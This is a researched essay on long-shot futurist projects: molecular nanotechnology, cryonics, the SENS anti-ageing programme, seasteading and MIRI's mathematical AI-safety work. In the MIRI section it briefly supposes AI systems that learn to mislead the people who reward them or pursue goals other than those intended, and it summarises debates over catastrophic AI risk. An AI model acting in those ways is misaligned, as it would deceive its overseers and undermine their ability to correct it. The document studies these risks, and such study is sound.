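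The argument from biology is that cells already do something like this. Enzymes hold molecules in the right position to react, and ribosomes build proteins by linking small molecules in the order that genes specify. Both work despite constant jostling from heat and despite quantum uncertainty, so these effects can't rule out molecular machinery in general. But cells work in water with soft materials, and Drexler wanted to make diamond and metals.

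Drexler's argument from physics is that smaller machines work faster. If every part of a machine shrinks by a factor of a million but moves at the same speed, each movement covers a millionth of the distance and takes a millionth of the time. Drexler concluded that the machine would process a million times as much material for its weight in the same time. A factory robot that needs a day to handle its own weight in parts would need less than a tenth of a second at that scale. He also calculated that, with suitable molecules, a device could carry out around a million reactions a second about as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

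Even at that speed, a single assembler would be useless for manufacturing. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a device that added one atom with each reaction would take about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. Making it in a day would take about 600 billion devices. Drexler therefore needed machines that could build more machines. Starting from one, forty doublings would be enough. This makes the investment unattractive, because the first working assembler would be extremely expensive and have little practical use, and nearly all the rewards would come at the end.

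Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cages of carbon atoms, and he traced his interest in nanotechnology to reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991. But he thought assemblers were impossible, for two reasons he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a reaction, a machine would need a tiny finger for each atom involved. The fingers would be too big to fit because they would be made of atoms themselves, and the atoms they picked up would stick to them.

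Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine has to position only the molecule as a whole, and enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers. Smalley then asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He argued that enzymes work only in water and so could never make steel, silicon or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. He asked Drexler to describe any enzyme-like chemistry he had in mind that worked without water.

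In his reply, Drexler dropped the comparison with enzymes and described a desktop factory of conveyors and positioning arms, controlled by computers and containing no liquid. Smalley, exasperated, wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly produce a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He argued that the atoms have to move together along a particular path, and that a simple arm cannot steer them all. He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children" with stories of self-replicating robots.

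Both sides claimed a concession. Smalley was pleased that Drexler agreed the fingers were impossible, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded to prepare society for new technologies, announced that Smalley now accepted assemblers with enzyme-like tools. Drexler's argument about the fingers was stronger, since Smalley was attacking a design nobody had proposed. Smalley also overstated his point about water, because chemists had made some enzymes work in other solvents since the 1980s. His point about the short list of reactions was better. In reply, Drexler could cite calculations by himself and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, but no experiment.

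Smalley thought that Drexler's failure to offer a working strategy was an admission that the idea couldn't work. That doesn't follow, but the missing strategy mattered a great deal to anyone deciding what to fund. Drexler did have a route in mind. Researchers would first use molecules that assemble themselves to make simple machines in liquid, then use those machines to partly control where reactions happen, and then use that control to build better machines. He insisted that separate science projects would never get there and that someone had to design and coordinate the whole system, which meant asking for a large engineering programme before anyone had demonstrated its central process.

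KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) described United States policy as excluding molecular assembly. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main federal programme, instead funded nanoscale materials science, chemistry and electronics. The New Atlantis (2004) found some irony in this, because politicians who discussed the industrial promise of nanotechnology were picturing Drexler's factories, while the industry's actual aims were closer to stain-resistant trousers. The same article defended Drexler and argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him.

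Drexler blamed the "dangerous illusion" that his goal was infeasible. Smalley's prestige probably did hurt Drexler, and Smalley openly worried that frightening stories would turn the public against the whole field. Another, more ordinary explanation is that Drexler's programme would have had little to show for years, even if he was right about the physics. A laboratory studying carbon nanotubes could publish within the term of a grant, and a company could sell a coating long before anyone had a molecular factory.

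He had once expected nanotechnology in 2015. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease. Nobody has built an assembler, but some of the early stages on Drexler's route have gone well. Chemists have made molecules with moving parts, biologists now design new proteins by computer, and physicists can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, though slowly and on carefully prepared surfaces. These fields developed largely without Drexler's plan, because each produced results that other scientists wanted for their own sake. The Foresight Institute survives and now also works on longevity and AI.

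### Keeping bodies cold until somebody can repair them

Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, started the cryonics movement with *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1964. He bet that the structure of a brain could outlast the declaration of death, that extreme cold would stop it from decaying, and that people in the future might be able and willing to repair it. He did not need to know how they would do it, but Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* recounts that he imagined "huge surgeon-machines" working for decades or even centuries to restore a frozen brain, perhaps molecule by molecule.

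Nanotechnology lacked an affordable next step, but cryonics is affordable to start. People can buy a steel capsule and liquid nitrogen and leave the difficult science for later. However, the nitrogen boils away, and somebody has to keep replacing it until researchers elsewhere invent a way to repair the frozen bodies. One long interruption would ruin the preservation. Ettinger's hope therefore depended on an organisation that could pay its bills indefinitely.

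The first cryonics organisations could not keep bodies frozen for ten years. Robert Nelson, a television repairman, became president of the Cryonics Society of California, which froze the psychologist James Bedford in January 1967. According to *The First Suspension* (Perry, 1991), Ettinger had guessed that "most of us" would be frozen by methods that did no damage. Bedford's freezing was crude, but his relatives took charge of his body at once and his son looked after it for about two decades. Michael Perry, a cryonicist who writes for the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, compiled a history of the early failures in a column first published in 1992. He found that of 17 documented freezings up to the end of 1973, all but Bedford's had failed (Perry, 1992).

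The worst losses were at Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles, where Nelson bought an underground vault in a cemetery. He already had three bodies on dry ice at a mortuary, and the mortician, Joseph Klockgether, wanted them removed. The two men cut open a capsule that held a fourth body and spent most of a night fitting all four inside. In May 1970 they lowered it into the vault. The relatives stopped paying, and Nelson later told a court that he had maintained the capsule for another year and a half. Perry concludes that Nelson had quietly let the four bodies thaw by about the end of 1971.

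A second capsule at Chatsworth held three people, including an eight-year-old girl. By mid-1974 it had failed and had been without liquid nitrogen for a long time. Nelson's work ended in April 1979 when the last two bodies thawed, bringing the total thawed to nine. Relatives sued, and the court found Nelson liable for fraud and both him and Klockgether liable for intentional infliction of emotional distress, with damages of nearly $1 million. Klockgether's insurers paid $400,000. Nelson, who had little money, paid only his lawyers. Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle* reported that the relatives of three of the dead had paid a total of $31,294.

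Nelson denied having done anything criminal and blamed the failure on bad decisions and poverty. "It didn't work. It failed. There was no money," he told a reporter. Best's *A History of Cryonics* supports part of this account, since Nelson had accepted most of his patients as charity cases or let the families pay as they went along. The hope of revival may have made this mistake easier, because refusing people for lack of funds looks like abandoning them if being frozen today is their only chance of living again. But compassion cannot excuse concealing the failure from relatives, who went on believing that revival was possible after the chance had gone.

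Lack of money doesn't explain every failure. At a similar vault in New Jersey, a policeman named Nicholas DeBlasio looked after the frozen bodies of his wife and another woman. He checked the capsule only every seven weeks, by which time the nitrogen had nearly run out, and it had no instruments to show the temperature or nitrogen level. Ice sealed the lid, and someone broke the ice with a hammer or something similar, which caused a leak. After two more failures, DeBlasio buried both women in 1980. Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who helped to remove the bodies, said the two women had lost their chance through "lack of sense" rather than lack of money.

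Prices from a little later show how poorly pay-as-you-go suited permanent storage. Cryonics (1981), a movement magazine, listed the charges of Trans Time, a storage company in California. Freezing a whole body cost about $20,200, including standby staff and transport, and storage cost another $2,600 a year. Covering that storage permanently would take $130,000 invested at two per cent above inflation, more than six times the price of the freezing. Storing only the head cost $900 a year, which would take $45,000. Families in the 1970s had paid for the freezing and promised to pay for storage, but then they moved away, lost interest or ran out of money.

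Alcor, founded in 1972, now asks for the full sum in advance, and most members provide it through life insurance. Perry has an obvious interest in separating Alcor from the disasters before it, but his evidence suggests that such failures have become rare. One exception came in 1994, when a court ordered Alcor to give up the remains of a woman whose will said she did not want to be frozen. In his updated account of 2014, Perry estimated about a dozen new cases a year across the movement. On the fiftieth anniversary of Bedford's freezing, Smithsonian Magazine reported that he was in Alcor's building in Arizona with 148 others. Alcor has lasted, but it remains much smaller than the worldwide programme Ettinger expected.

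Research on animal brains has made the first part of the bet more plausible. The Brain Preservation Foundation offered prizes for keeping the fine structure of a brain intact, and awarded one in 2016 for a rabbit's brain and another in 2018 for a pig's. The winning team pumped in a chemical that fixes proteins in place, then cooled the brain until it turned glassy, without ice crystals. The connections between the nerve cells were still visible under an electron microscope. But the fixative is poisonous, so no one could revive such a brain by warming it up. A future surgeon would have to rebuild it chemically or copy its structure into a computer.

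Nobody knows whether the visible structure contains everything that makes up a person's memories and character. A good result in a healthy laboratory animal is also weak evidence about someone frozen hours after dying in hospital. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota cooled rat kidneys to a glassy state, rewarmed them and transplanted them successfully. This is real progress toward reversible organ storage, but no one has done it with a brain. Storage, the problem that defeated Nelson, now looks manageable, but the repair that cryonics depends on is still not possible.

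### Repairing ageing one kind of damage at a time

Aubrey de Grey, a British computer scientist who had turned to biology, proposed to make cryonics unnecessary. He argued that researchers did not have to understand everything about how the body ages. Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps us alive, causes damage as a side effect, and the damage eventually causes disease. Doctors usually treat the disease, and many biologists hoped to slow the metabolism. De Grey wanted to remove the damage before it made people ill. He called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS.

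He sorted the damage into seven kinds, each needing its own repair: lost cells, cells that multiply too much, cells that should have died, mutations in the mitochondria that supply a cell with energy, waste inside cells, waste between cells, and stiffening of the tissue that holds cells together. For example, he proposed putting working copies of the genes affected by mitochondrial mutations in the cell's nucleus, where they are safer, and using enzymes or other molecules to break down waste.

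The treatments would not need to be perfect at first. If a therapy gave people of sixty another twenty healthy years, researchers would have that time to improve it, and the patients would survive if the next version arrived before the first stopped helping. A person's remaining life expectancy ordinarily falls by about a year every year. If medicine keeps adding more than a year every year, remaining life expectancy never runs out. De Grey called the point at which this begins "longevity escape velocity". According to Drug Discovery & Development's *SENS Research Foundation cuts ties with Aubrey de Grey*, he became known for claiming that medicine could "cure" ageing in the coming decades.

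Many specialists were scornful of SENS. In 2005 Huber Warner and 27 other researchers on ageing wrote in *EMBO Reports* that none of de Grey's proposed therapies had lengthened the life of any organism, and that informed scientists did not respect the programme. *Technology Review* then offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was so wrong that it did not deserve a learned debate. Its judges decided in 2006 that nobody had shown this, but they did not find the programme convincing. Again, it was easier to argue that the idea was possible than to show that it worked. De Grey could name a plausible treatment for each kind of damage, but as his critics could point out, he had not tested most of the treatments, or tested them together.

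The whole programme is much riskier than any single part because it needs several repairs to work. If each of seven repairs independently had an 80 per cent chance of working by some date, the chance of all seven working would be only 21 per cent. The real chances are unknown and not independent, but one kind of damage that doctors cannot repair might be enough to kill the patient. Unlike Drexler's programme, SENS could attract patients and investors to individual repairs, since a drug that clears waste from the arteries would be valuable even if nobody ever cured ageing.

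De Grey co-founded the SENS Research Foundation in California in 2009 to develop them. *Why SENS makes sense*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the foundation's spending at $3 million to $5 million a year since 2012. De Grey had said in interviews that it could use more than ten times as much before extra money began to do noticeably less good. He also estimated that $2.50 would prevent one death from ageing. At that rate, spending $50 million a year for ten years would prevent 200 million deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in three and a half years. The estimate makes sense only if the programme succeeds and the money brings success forward by years, which his critics doubted.

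The foundation's crisis began in August 2021, when Laura Deming and Celine Halioua, who both led organisations in the longevity field, publicly accused de Grey of sexual harassment. Deming said he had written to her about his love life when she was 17. The foundation placed him on leave and hired a law firm to investigate. On 21 August its board dismissed him. The reason it gave, quoted by Fierce Biotech, was that he had indirectly tried to pressure someone taking part in the investigation.

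De Grey admitted sending inappropriate emails a decade earlier and expressed regret. He disputed the board's view of his contact with Halioua. According to Endpoints News' *Anti-aging research foundation sacks CSO Aubrey de Grey*, he said he had approached her through a mutual friend to encourage her to identify "the true guilty party/parties", so that she would not seem to be hindering the inquiry. According to the summary in BioSpace's *Inappropriate Sexual Behavior Allegations Confirmed Against Aubrey de Grey*, the law firm's report upheld the two women's complaints of unwanted overtures.

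The longevity news site lifespan.io, which disclosed ties to both sides, gave a milder summary in *Investigation of Dr. Aubrey de Grey Concludes*. As the site understood it, the investigator found that de Grey may have acted improperly on two occasions and had tried to influence a complainant, but cleared him of involvement in the loss of Halioua's scholarship. A second investigation reported that there may have been further "limited boundary-crossing" over twelve years. Stolyarov (2021), in *Aubrey de Grey Did Not Receive Fair Treatment in the Investigation*, complained that the board had fired him before the first investigation was finished and then used the investigation's report to justify the firing.

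These events show how much the foundation depended on one man, though they have no bearing on whether the therapies work. Kevin Perrott, a member of the board that had dismissed de Grey, wrote that he wanted him back because nobody else could handle all the science. In SENS Research Foundation's *A Message from the SRF Board of Directors*, the board offered de Grey a directorship on condition that he first complete the recommendations of a professional he had engaged. He refused, and by January 2025 he was president of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation.

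In October 2024 the foundation merged with lifespan.io, as the Lifespan Research Institute announced in *lifespan.io and SENS Research Foundation Unite* (2024). The new institute keeps the research centre in Mountain View and the goal of defeating age-related disease, but combines its own experiments with news, education and a network for investors. Its profile, *Lifespan Research Institute*, lists several companies that grew out of SENS research. One of them, Cyclarity Therapeutics, has reached the clinical stage with a drug meant to remove a toxic form of cholesterol from cells. Revel Pharmaceuticals works on the stiffening of arteries, and a third company is developing an enzyme against a common cause of blindness in old age. The profile describes a fourth, Covalent Bioscience, in the past tense.

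These companies are the clearest partial success among the four projects. If Cyclarity's drug works, it will help people who have never heard of escape velocity. But the companies must run trials for one disease at a time, which cost far more than the foundation's old budget, and no one has yet shown that a set of such repairs makes people live much longer. Sandberg, looking back on the transhumanism of the 1990s for Gizmodo, named "imminent life extension" among the ideas that now seem quaint.

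### A country on the water

Seasteading is the only one of these projects whose physical possibility was never in doubt, since ships and oil platforms already house people at sea. Patri Friedman, a libertarian software engineer, and Wayne Gramlich, an engineer who had coined the word from "sea" and "homestead", founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with half a million dollars from the investor Peter Thiel. Friedman hoped that small floating communities would try out new kinds of government and that people who disliked one community could move to another. Governments would then have to compete for citizens as companies compete for customers.

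Gramlich told Baxter (2025), in *Seasteading is making a comeback*, that he had never believed in the libertarian utopia and had joined because the engineering interested him. He kept reminding Friedman that people could practise any government they liked once they had the technology. He thought it silly that an earlier group, the Atlantis Project, had begun by writing a constitution. He wanted to save the institute's money and start with something small, but Friedman and the investor Joe Lonsdale voted to build a large seastead straight away. A global financial crisis followed, and the large seastead was never built.

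The engineering was also harder than it looked. Gramlich thought a house at sea might cost about a million dollars, which many people pay for a house on land, but a house on land comes with roads, water and electricity. Far from the coast, residents would have to import their food and fuel, and making fresh water from seawater would take energy they would also have to bring. These problems all have known solutions, but somebody has to pay for all of them at once, before the community has an economy.

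Hakai Magazine's *The Quest for a Floating Utopia* explains the legal limits on seasteads with the help of Surabhi Ranganathan, a law professor at Cambridge. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, and it controls the sea's economic resources out to 370 kilometres. Beyond that, anyone may build, but international treaties would not protect an independent platform. A vessel can get protection by flying a country's flag, but it is then subject to that country's law. CIMSEC's *Who Would Benefit Most from Seasteading?* notes that the Seasteading Institute acknowledged in a 2012 report that every ocean-going vessel must fly a state's flag to operate legally and without interference.

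Seasteaders therefore had to choose between settling far enough out to be free and close enough to land to get supplies. States had already put an end to earlier attempts at the second option. Italy destroyed a platform near its coast in 1968 after an engineer declared it the Republic of Rose Island, and in 1972 Tonga sent its army to a reef in the South Pacific to remove the flag and pile of sand that made up the Republic of Minerva.

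The Seasteading Institute decided to ask a government for permission. It had crowdfunded a design for a floating city in 2013, surveyed possible residents and tested models in a wave tank. In January 2017 it signed a memorandum of understanding with French Polynesia to study whether an island was feasible and prepare a "special governing framework" for it, according to Reason. A new company, Blue Frontiers, would build the island, which was to cover less than a hectare. Its founders hoped the island would pay no tax. itBoat's *The world's first man-made island appears in French Polynesia* gave a cost of $10 million to $50 million. According to Reason's *Seasteading Institute Comes to Agreement with French Polynesia About Developing a Seastead*, a seastead could be floating there in 2018.

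French Polynesia had a practical reason to be interested, because rising seas threaten its islands. World Economic Forum (2017) described the country as looking for a lifeline. But many residents did not want the project in their lagoon. Hundreds marched against it, and some complained that it would float in an important fishing area. RNZ (2018) reported that by the end of February 2018 the government was saying the deal had never been a legal document and had expired at the end of 2017.

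The participants explain the failure differently. The Seasteading Institute blames a small minority who spread misinformation during an election campaign to discredit the president. It also mentions a cryptocurrency crash and reports that the remaining funds were returned. Marc Collins Chen, who brokered the agreement on the Polynesian side, calls himself "fully responsible" for bringing the institute in and probably for the failure. He told Baxter that the exemptions from taxes and labour laws had become untenable because they seemed "neo-colonial" in a former colony. He had urged his American partners to build something that floated before they talked about governance.

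Collins Chen's account explains more. An election can turn any project into a target, but the special rules made this one an easy target. Those rules were the reason the institute wanted an island at all, so its political vision directly hurt the project. A company that only wanted to test floating houses in a lagoon would have had much less to ask for.

The next attempt went ahead without asking anyone's permission. In February 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American who had made money from bitcoin, and his partner Nadia Summergirl spent their first night in a six-metre-wide cabin 26 kilometres off Phuket in Thailand. A German engineer, Rüdiger Koch, had designed it. The cabin leaned by ten degrees because of a construction error, and a trip for groceries took four days. It was just outside Thailand's territorial waters but well inside the zone where Thailand controls economic resources, and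 it flew no flag. In April the Thai navy declared that it threatened national sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled by boat to Singapore, and the authorities towed the cabin ashore. Elwartowski says he never meant to found a state, since he would prefer a world without states.

He, Koch and Summergirl moved to Panama, where their company, Ocean Builders, planned twenty luxury floating homes less than a kilometre from the shore. In early 2020 their workshop was still empty because the pandemic had delayed the equipment. The company intended to move into deeper water later, when it would be "just a matter of scale and economics", the same two problems that had held back everyone before them.

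Seasteaders have since put structures in the water. The Seasteading Institute's *Seasteads on two sides of the world* reports two launches in 2024. Ocean Builders' Alpha Deep, in Panama, has an underwater room and is meant for higher waves outside territorial waters, and a helicopter has landed on its roof. In the Philippines, a company called ArkPad launched a modular floating home intended to support a fish farm. Cates (2026), a former ambassador for the institute who writes on its site, says that ArkPad's prototype has survived several typhoons and that the company now has a floating resort for visitors. These reports come from promoters, but a house that stays afloat through a typhoon supports the case for seasteading better than a written constitution does, and builders can sell such houses while they work on the next model.

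Collins Chen used the engineering for a different purpose. He co-founded Oceanix, which calls itself apolitical and wants to give crowded coastal cities more room as the sea rises, under the laws those cities already have. It plans a floating district off Busan, South Korea, partly funded by the United Nations' environmental arm. Collins Chen told Baxter in 2025 that construction would start in 2026.

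Friedman's original goal still has no legal basis. The Seasteading Institute claims to have inspired at least eleven enterprises, but according to *What is Seasteading?*, its next step is to acquire a maritime flag that all of them can use. Without a flag, a seastead that moves beyond territorial waters has no state to protect it if a navy intervenes.

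## MIRI's search for a mathematical solution

The Singularity Institute could not test its work the way chemists test a reaction or doctors test a drug. By 2012 it wanted a theory that would make the first superintelligence safe, and its leaders expected to get only one chance to use it. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, argued in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that people who avert a disaster from some other technology gain only years or decades before the next threat, while people who build a Friendly AI may secure a good future "permanently", by which he meant for several billion years. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and had just advised donors not to give to the institute.

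### A charity evaluator's objections

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) imagined that the institute had a proof that its machine was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent once someone switched the machine on. The proof might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might misunderstand the world. On the institute's own view, even a small error in any of these would probably be fatal. Karnofsky's underlying reason was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and this plan allowed no experiment before someone switched the machine on.

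Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool, such as Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. He thought that advanced AI would probably begin as a tool, which people could test safely and then use to help design anything more ambitious.

Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that somebody would have to turn into mathematics. A program might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer when no human could check why it should work. If its designers rewarded it for plans that people liked, it might learn to mislead those people. He also pointed out that factory robots and trading programs act without asking permission because waiting for a human costs too much. Both men were partly right. Large language models reached the public as programs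 that answered questions, and researchers could test them repeatedly. Companies then gave them ways to act on their own, for much the same commercial reasons the institute had given.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. He saw weak arguments, few impressive endorsements and no achievements to support the belief in the staff's superior rationality. The staff spent much of their time on things other than AI. In an interview with Karnofsky (2011), members of the institute mentioned a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet. The institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year.

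Many of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leading figures did too, since they thought the chance was not tiny. But four years later, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he had met relied mainly on it. An organisation with such supporters can raise money without showing progress.

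Muehlhauser accepted many of the complaints about past competence and said he was already hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the institute. He attributed the lack of research to a lack of money and people. A serious team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, so the institute had spent its time building a community that might supply both.

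Under the reply, a reader suggested that governments could ban dangerous AI research. Muehlhauser answered that a worldwide ban would be unenforceable because AI research needs "a few computers", whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and heavy equipment. Twelve years later, the institute made an international halt its main goal.

### Why mathematics came first

In April 2013 the institute, recently renamed MIRI, said it would now do only research (MIRI 2013). Rationality training had moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired the annual conference. MIRI said Oxford and Cambridge could speak to the public with more authority, so it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

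MIRI chose mathematics over philosophy partly because it could state the mathematical problems clearly, whereas nobody yet knew how to state a question like what humanity really values. Mathematicians could also work on a well-defined problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future. When MIRI posted a draft result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

The effort was tiny. MIRI's first workshop, in November 2012, had four participants, and the second had twelve. Later workshops would have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky planning to describe the open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps drafting them on Facebook, while three colleagues ran the administration and workshops. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, about as much public research on Friendly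 AI appeared that year as in all previous years combined.

One of the problems concerned an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The AI could approve a successor that used a weaker system, and that successor could approve a still weaker one, but each generation could then prove less than the last. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. A self-improving AI would presumably find some way around it, and the researchers wanted to know how before anyone built one.

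Nate Soares, a former software engineer who became executive director in 2015, later gave the general argument for starting so early. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) argued that the more powerful a machine is, the more precisely its makers must aim it, and that existing ideas of "optimisation" and "aiming" were too confused for this purpose. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. In the same way, engineers who train an AI to do well by some measure might get a machine that pursues something else, and they might not understand what they had made.

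Engineers often build things first and explain them afterwards. Steam engines worked for more than a century before physicists had a good theory of heat. The theory still came in time to be useful because a boiler explosion killed only the people nearby, and other engineers could make the next boiler safer. MIRI's case for developing the theory first therefore depended on the premise that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from the failure.

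### A market in mathematical sentences

MIRI's best-known result is about how to be reasonably uncertain in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory describes uncertainty about things like an unseen coin toss, but it works badly for something like the 87,653rd digit of π, which anyone could calculate given enough time. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from the rest of arithmetic, and the rules of probability require a perfect reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. No real reasoner can meet this standard, because working out all the consequences of what it knows would take forever.

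*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the perfect reasoner with a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner gives the sentence, so if shares in "the millionth digit is a 7" sell for 10 cents, the reasoner gives that sentence a probability of 10 per cent. Imaginary traders try to profit from bad prices while a slow process proves theorems and publishes them.

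Suppose the market charges 70 cents for "this program prints 3" and 70 cents for "this program prints 4", though the program prints only one number. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.40. At most one of the sentences is true, so the trader pays out at most $1 and makes at least 40 cents. If the market kept mispricing one program after another in this way, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

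A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. "Efficiently computable" means that the time a trader needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This restriction is necessary because a trader with unlimited time could calculate which sentences are true and beat any market that a computer can run. The remaining traders can still use every pattern that a reasonably fast program could spot.

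The research team proved that such a market is possible by describing a program that runs one. For any single trader, the program can find prices at which that trader would not trade. The program combines the strategies of more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader cannot profit. The market can also handle some famous paradoxes. For example, if a sentence states that its own price today is below 50 cents, any clear answer would be wrong, so its price stays extremely close to 50 cents and varies in a way no fast trader can predict.

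The mathematics is impressive. The paper lists 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a good reasoner, some of which cannot be combined. The team designed the program to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. A logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to each possible value of a distant digit of π, and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Aaronson called the work "a major 130-page paper" on a question that readers of his blog had raised repeatedly.

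But its guarantees apply only in the long run. A finite number of mistakes can give a trader only a finite profit, so someone could replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense and the market would still count as a logical inductor. People who switch on a powerful machine need to know what it will do that week. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their program uses its resources inefficiently and cannot choose which questions are worth thinking about.

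It also describes a machine's beliefs but doesn't specify its goals. A machine with excellent beliefs about arithmetic could have any goal, as Yudkowsky had realised more than ten years before. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) suggested one possible link between beliefs and goals. If an AI tries to learn what people want by watching them, and it sees someone make a losing move at chess, it should conclude that the player failed to see the consequences, not that they wanted to lose. A good model of limited reasoners might help it reach that conclusion. Nobody turned the suggestion into a method for training a real system.

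The result did help MIRI raise money. Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI and now led the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a one-year grant of $500,000 (MIRI, 2016) despite its technical advisers' doubts about MIRI's earlier papers. A very favourable outside review of logical induction helped persuade it to give more. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million, spread over two years, in 2020.

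### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI started a new programme alongside the old one. Soares described it as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks. The researchers would write software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares was hopeful that the work might eventually help address all the basic problems of making AI safe for limited tasks. He gave no technical details, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them.

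He had several reasons for the policy. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing papers took time. Its results might also help other people build powerful AI sooner. Some discoveries don't carry this risk, such as methods that track rounding errors in a calculation but don't speed it up. Others could become central to machine learning long after their invention, as probability theory did. Researchers cannot tell in advance which kind they will find, and some at MIRI noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought for fear of where these might lead. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the ideas private.

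Soares called the aim of this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was Michael Faraday, who filled notebooks with his intuitions about electricity before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Soares took this as a sign that such advances come from small groups and spread quickly once the ideas are clear. But Maxwell could build on Faraday's experiments because Faraday had published them for decades, so the example supports patience with half-formed ideas much better than it supports secrecy.

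Soares expected secrecy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit, get outside criticism and show donors that its work deserved support. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) had reported donations well past the third and last target. The next campaign raised $946,981 from 345 donors, short of its second target of $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). Secrecy may have deterred some donors, but cryptocurrency had increased the 2017 total and then lost most of its value in 2018. Hiring was also slow. By late 2018, MIRI had added two of the ten researchers it hoped to add in 2018 and 2019.

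Even a finished result could go unpublished. Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of the problem of how machines can build trustworthy successors. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", and said he now spent little time writing papers.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new programme had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main work. The announcement was unusually frank for a charity, but outsiders had almost nothing to examine, so they could not tell which ideas had failed or whether someone else might have made them work. Money was no longer the obstacle, and a few months later MIRI received the largest donation in its history, cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million.

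### From a theory to a treaty

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, so people should aim to die with a little more dignity. Readers could take the post as a joke because of its date, and he played with this at the end, but his later writing shows he meant most of it.

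He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Raising the odds from 1:999 to 2:999 therefore adds as much dignity as raising them from 1:2 to 1:1. The first change raises the probability of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point and the second by about 17 points, so under his old plan the second would have counted about 167 times as much. The new measure gives people a reason to keep working when their chances look terrible.

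It was also meant to keep them from acting recklessly. In 2000, Yudkowsky had favored haste because he believed the world was otherwise doomed. He now warned against plans that depend on a convenient but unlikely assumption, and against abandoning ordinary ethics because the situation is desperate.

"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", from June 2022, gave Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism in 43 numbered points. He would have accepted any method with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought nobody had one. He argued that engineers would have to train an AI where mistakes were survivable and then rely on it where they were not, and that many methods that worked in the first setting would fail in the second. He guessed that a textbook from a century in the future would contain simple ideas that work. People normally find such ideas through trial and error,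 but he expected the first serious failure to leave nobody alive to try again.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked with MIRI on some of its early mathematics, agreed that the danger was real but disputed this step. He replied that even if people must succeed on the first critical attempt, they can learn beforehand by studying weaker systems, which can show many of the same faults, and can use AI to help with the research. Who is right depends on how much a dangerous machine resembles the ones just before it. Yudkowsky's pessimism follows fairly easily if the change is sudden, but if it is gradual, incremental work is much more useful than MIRI had allowed.

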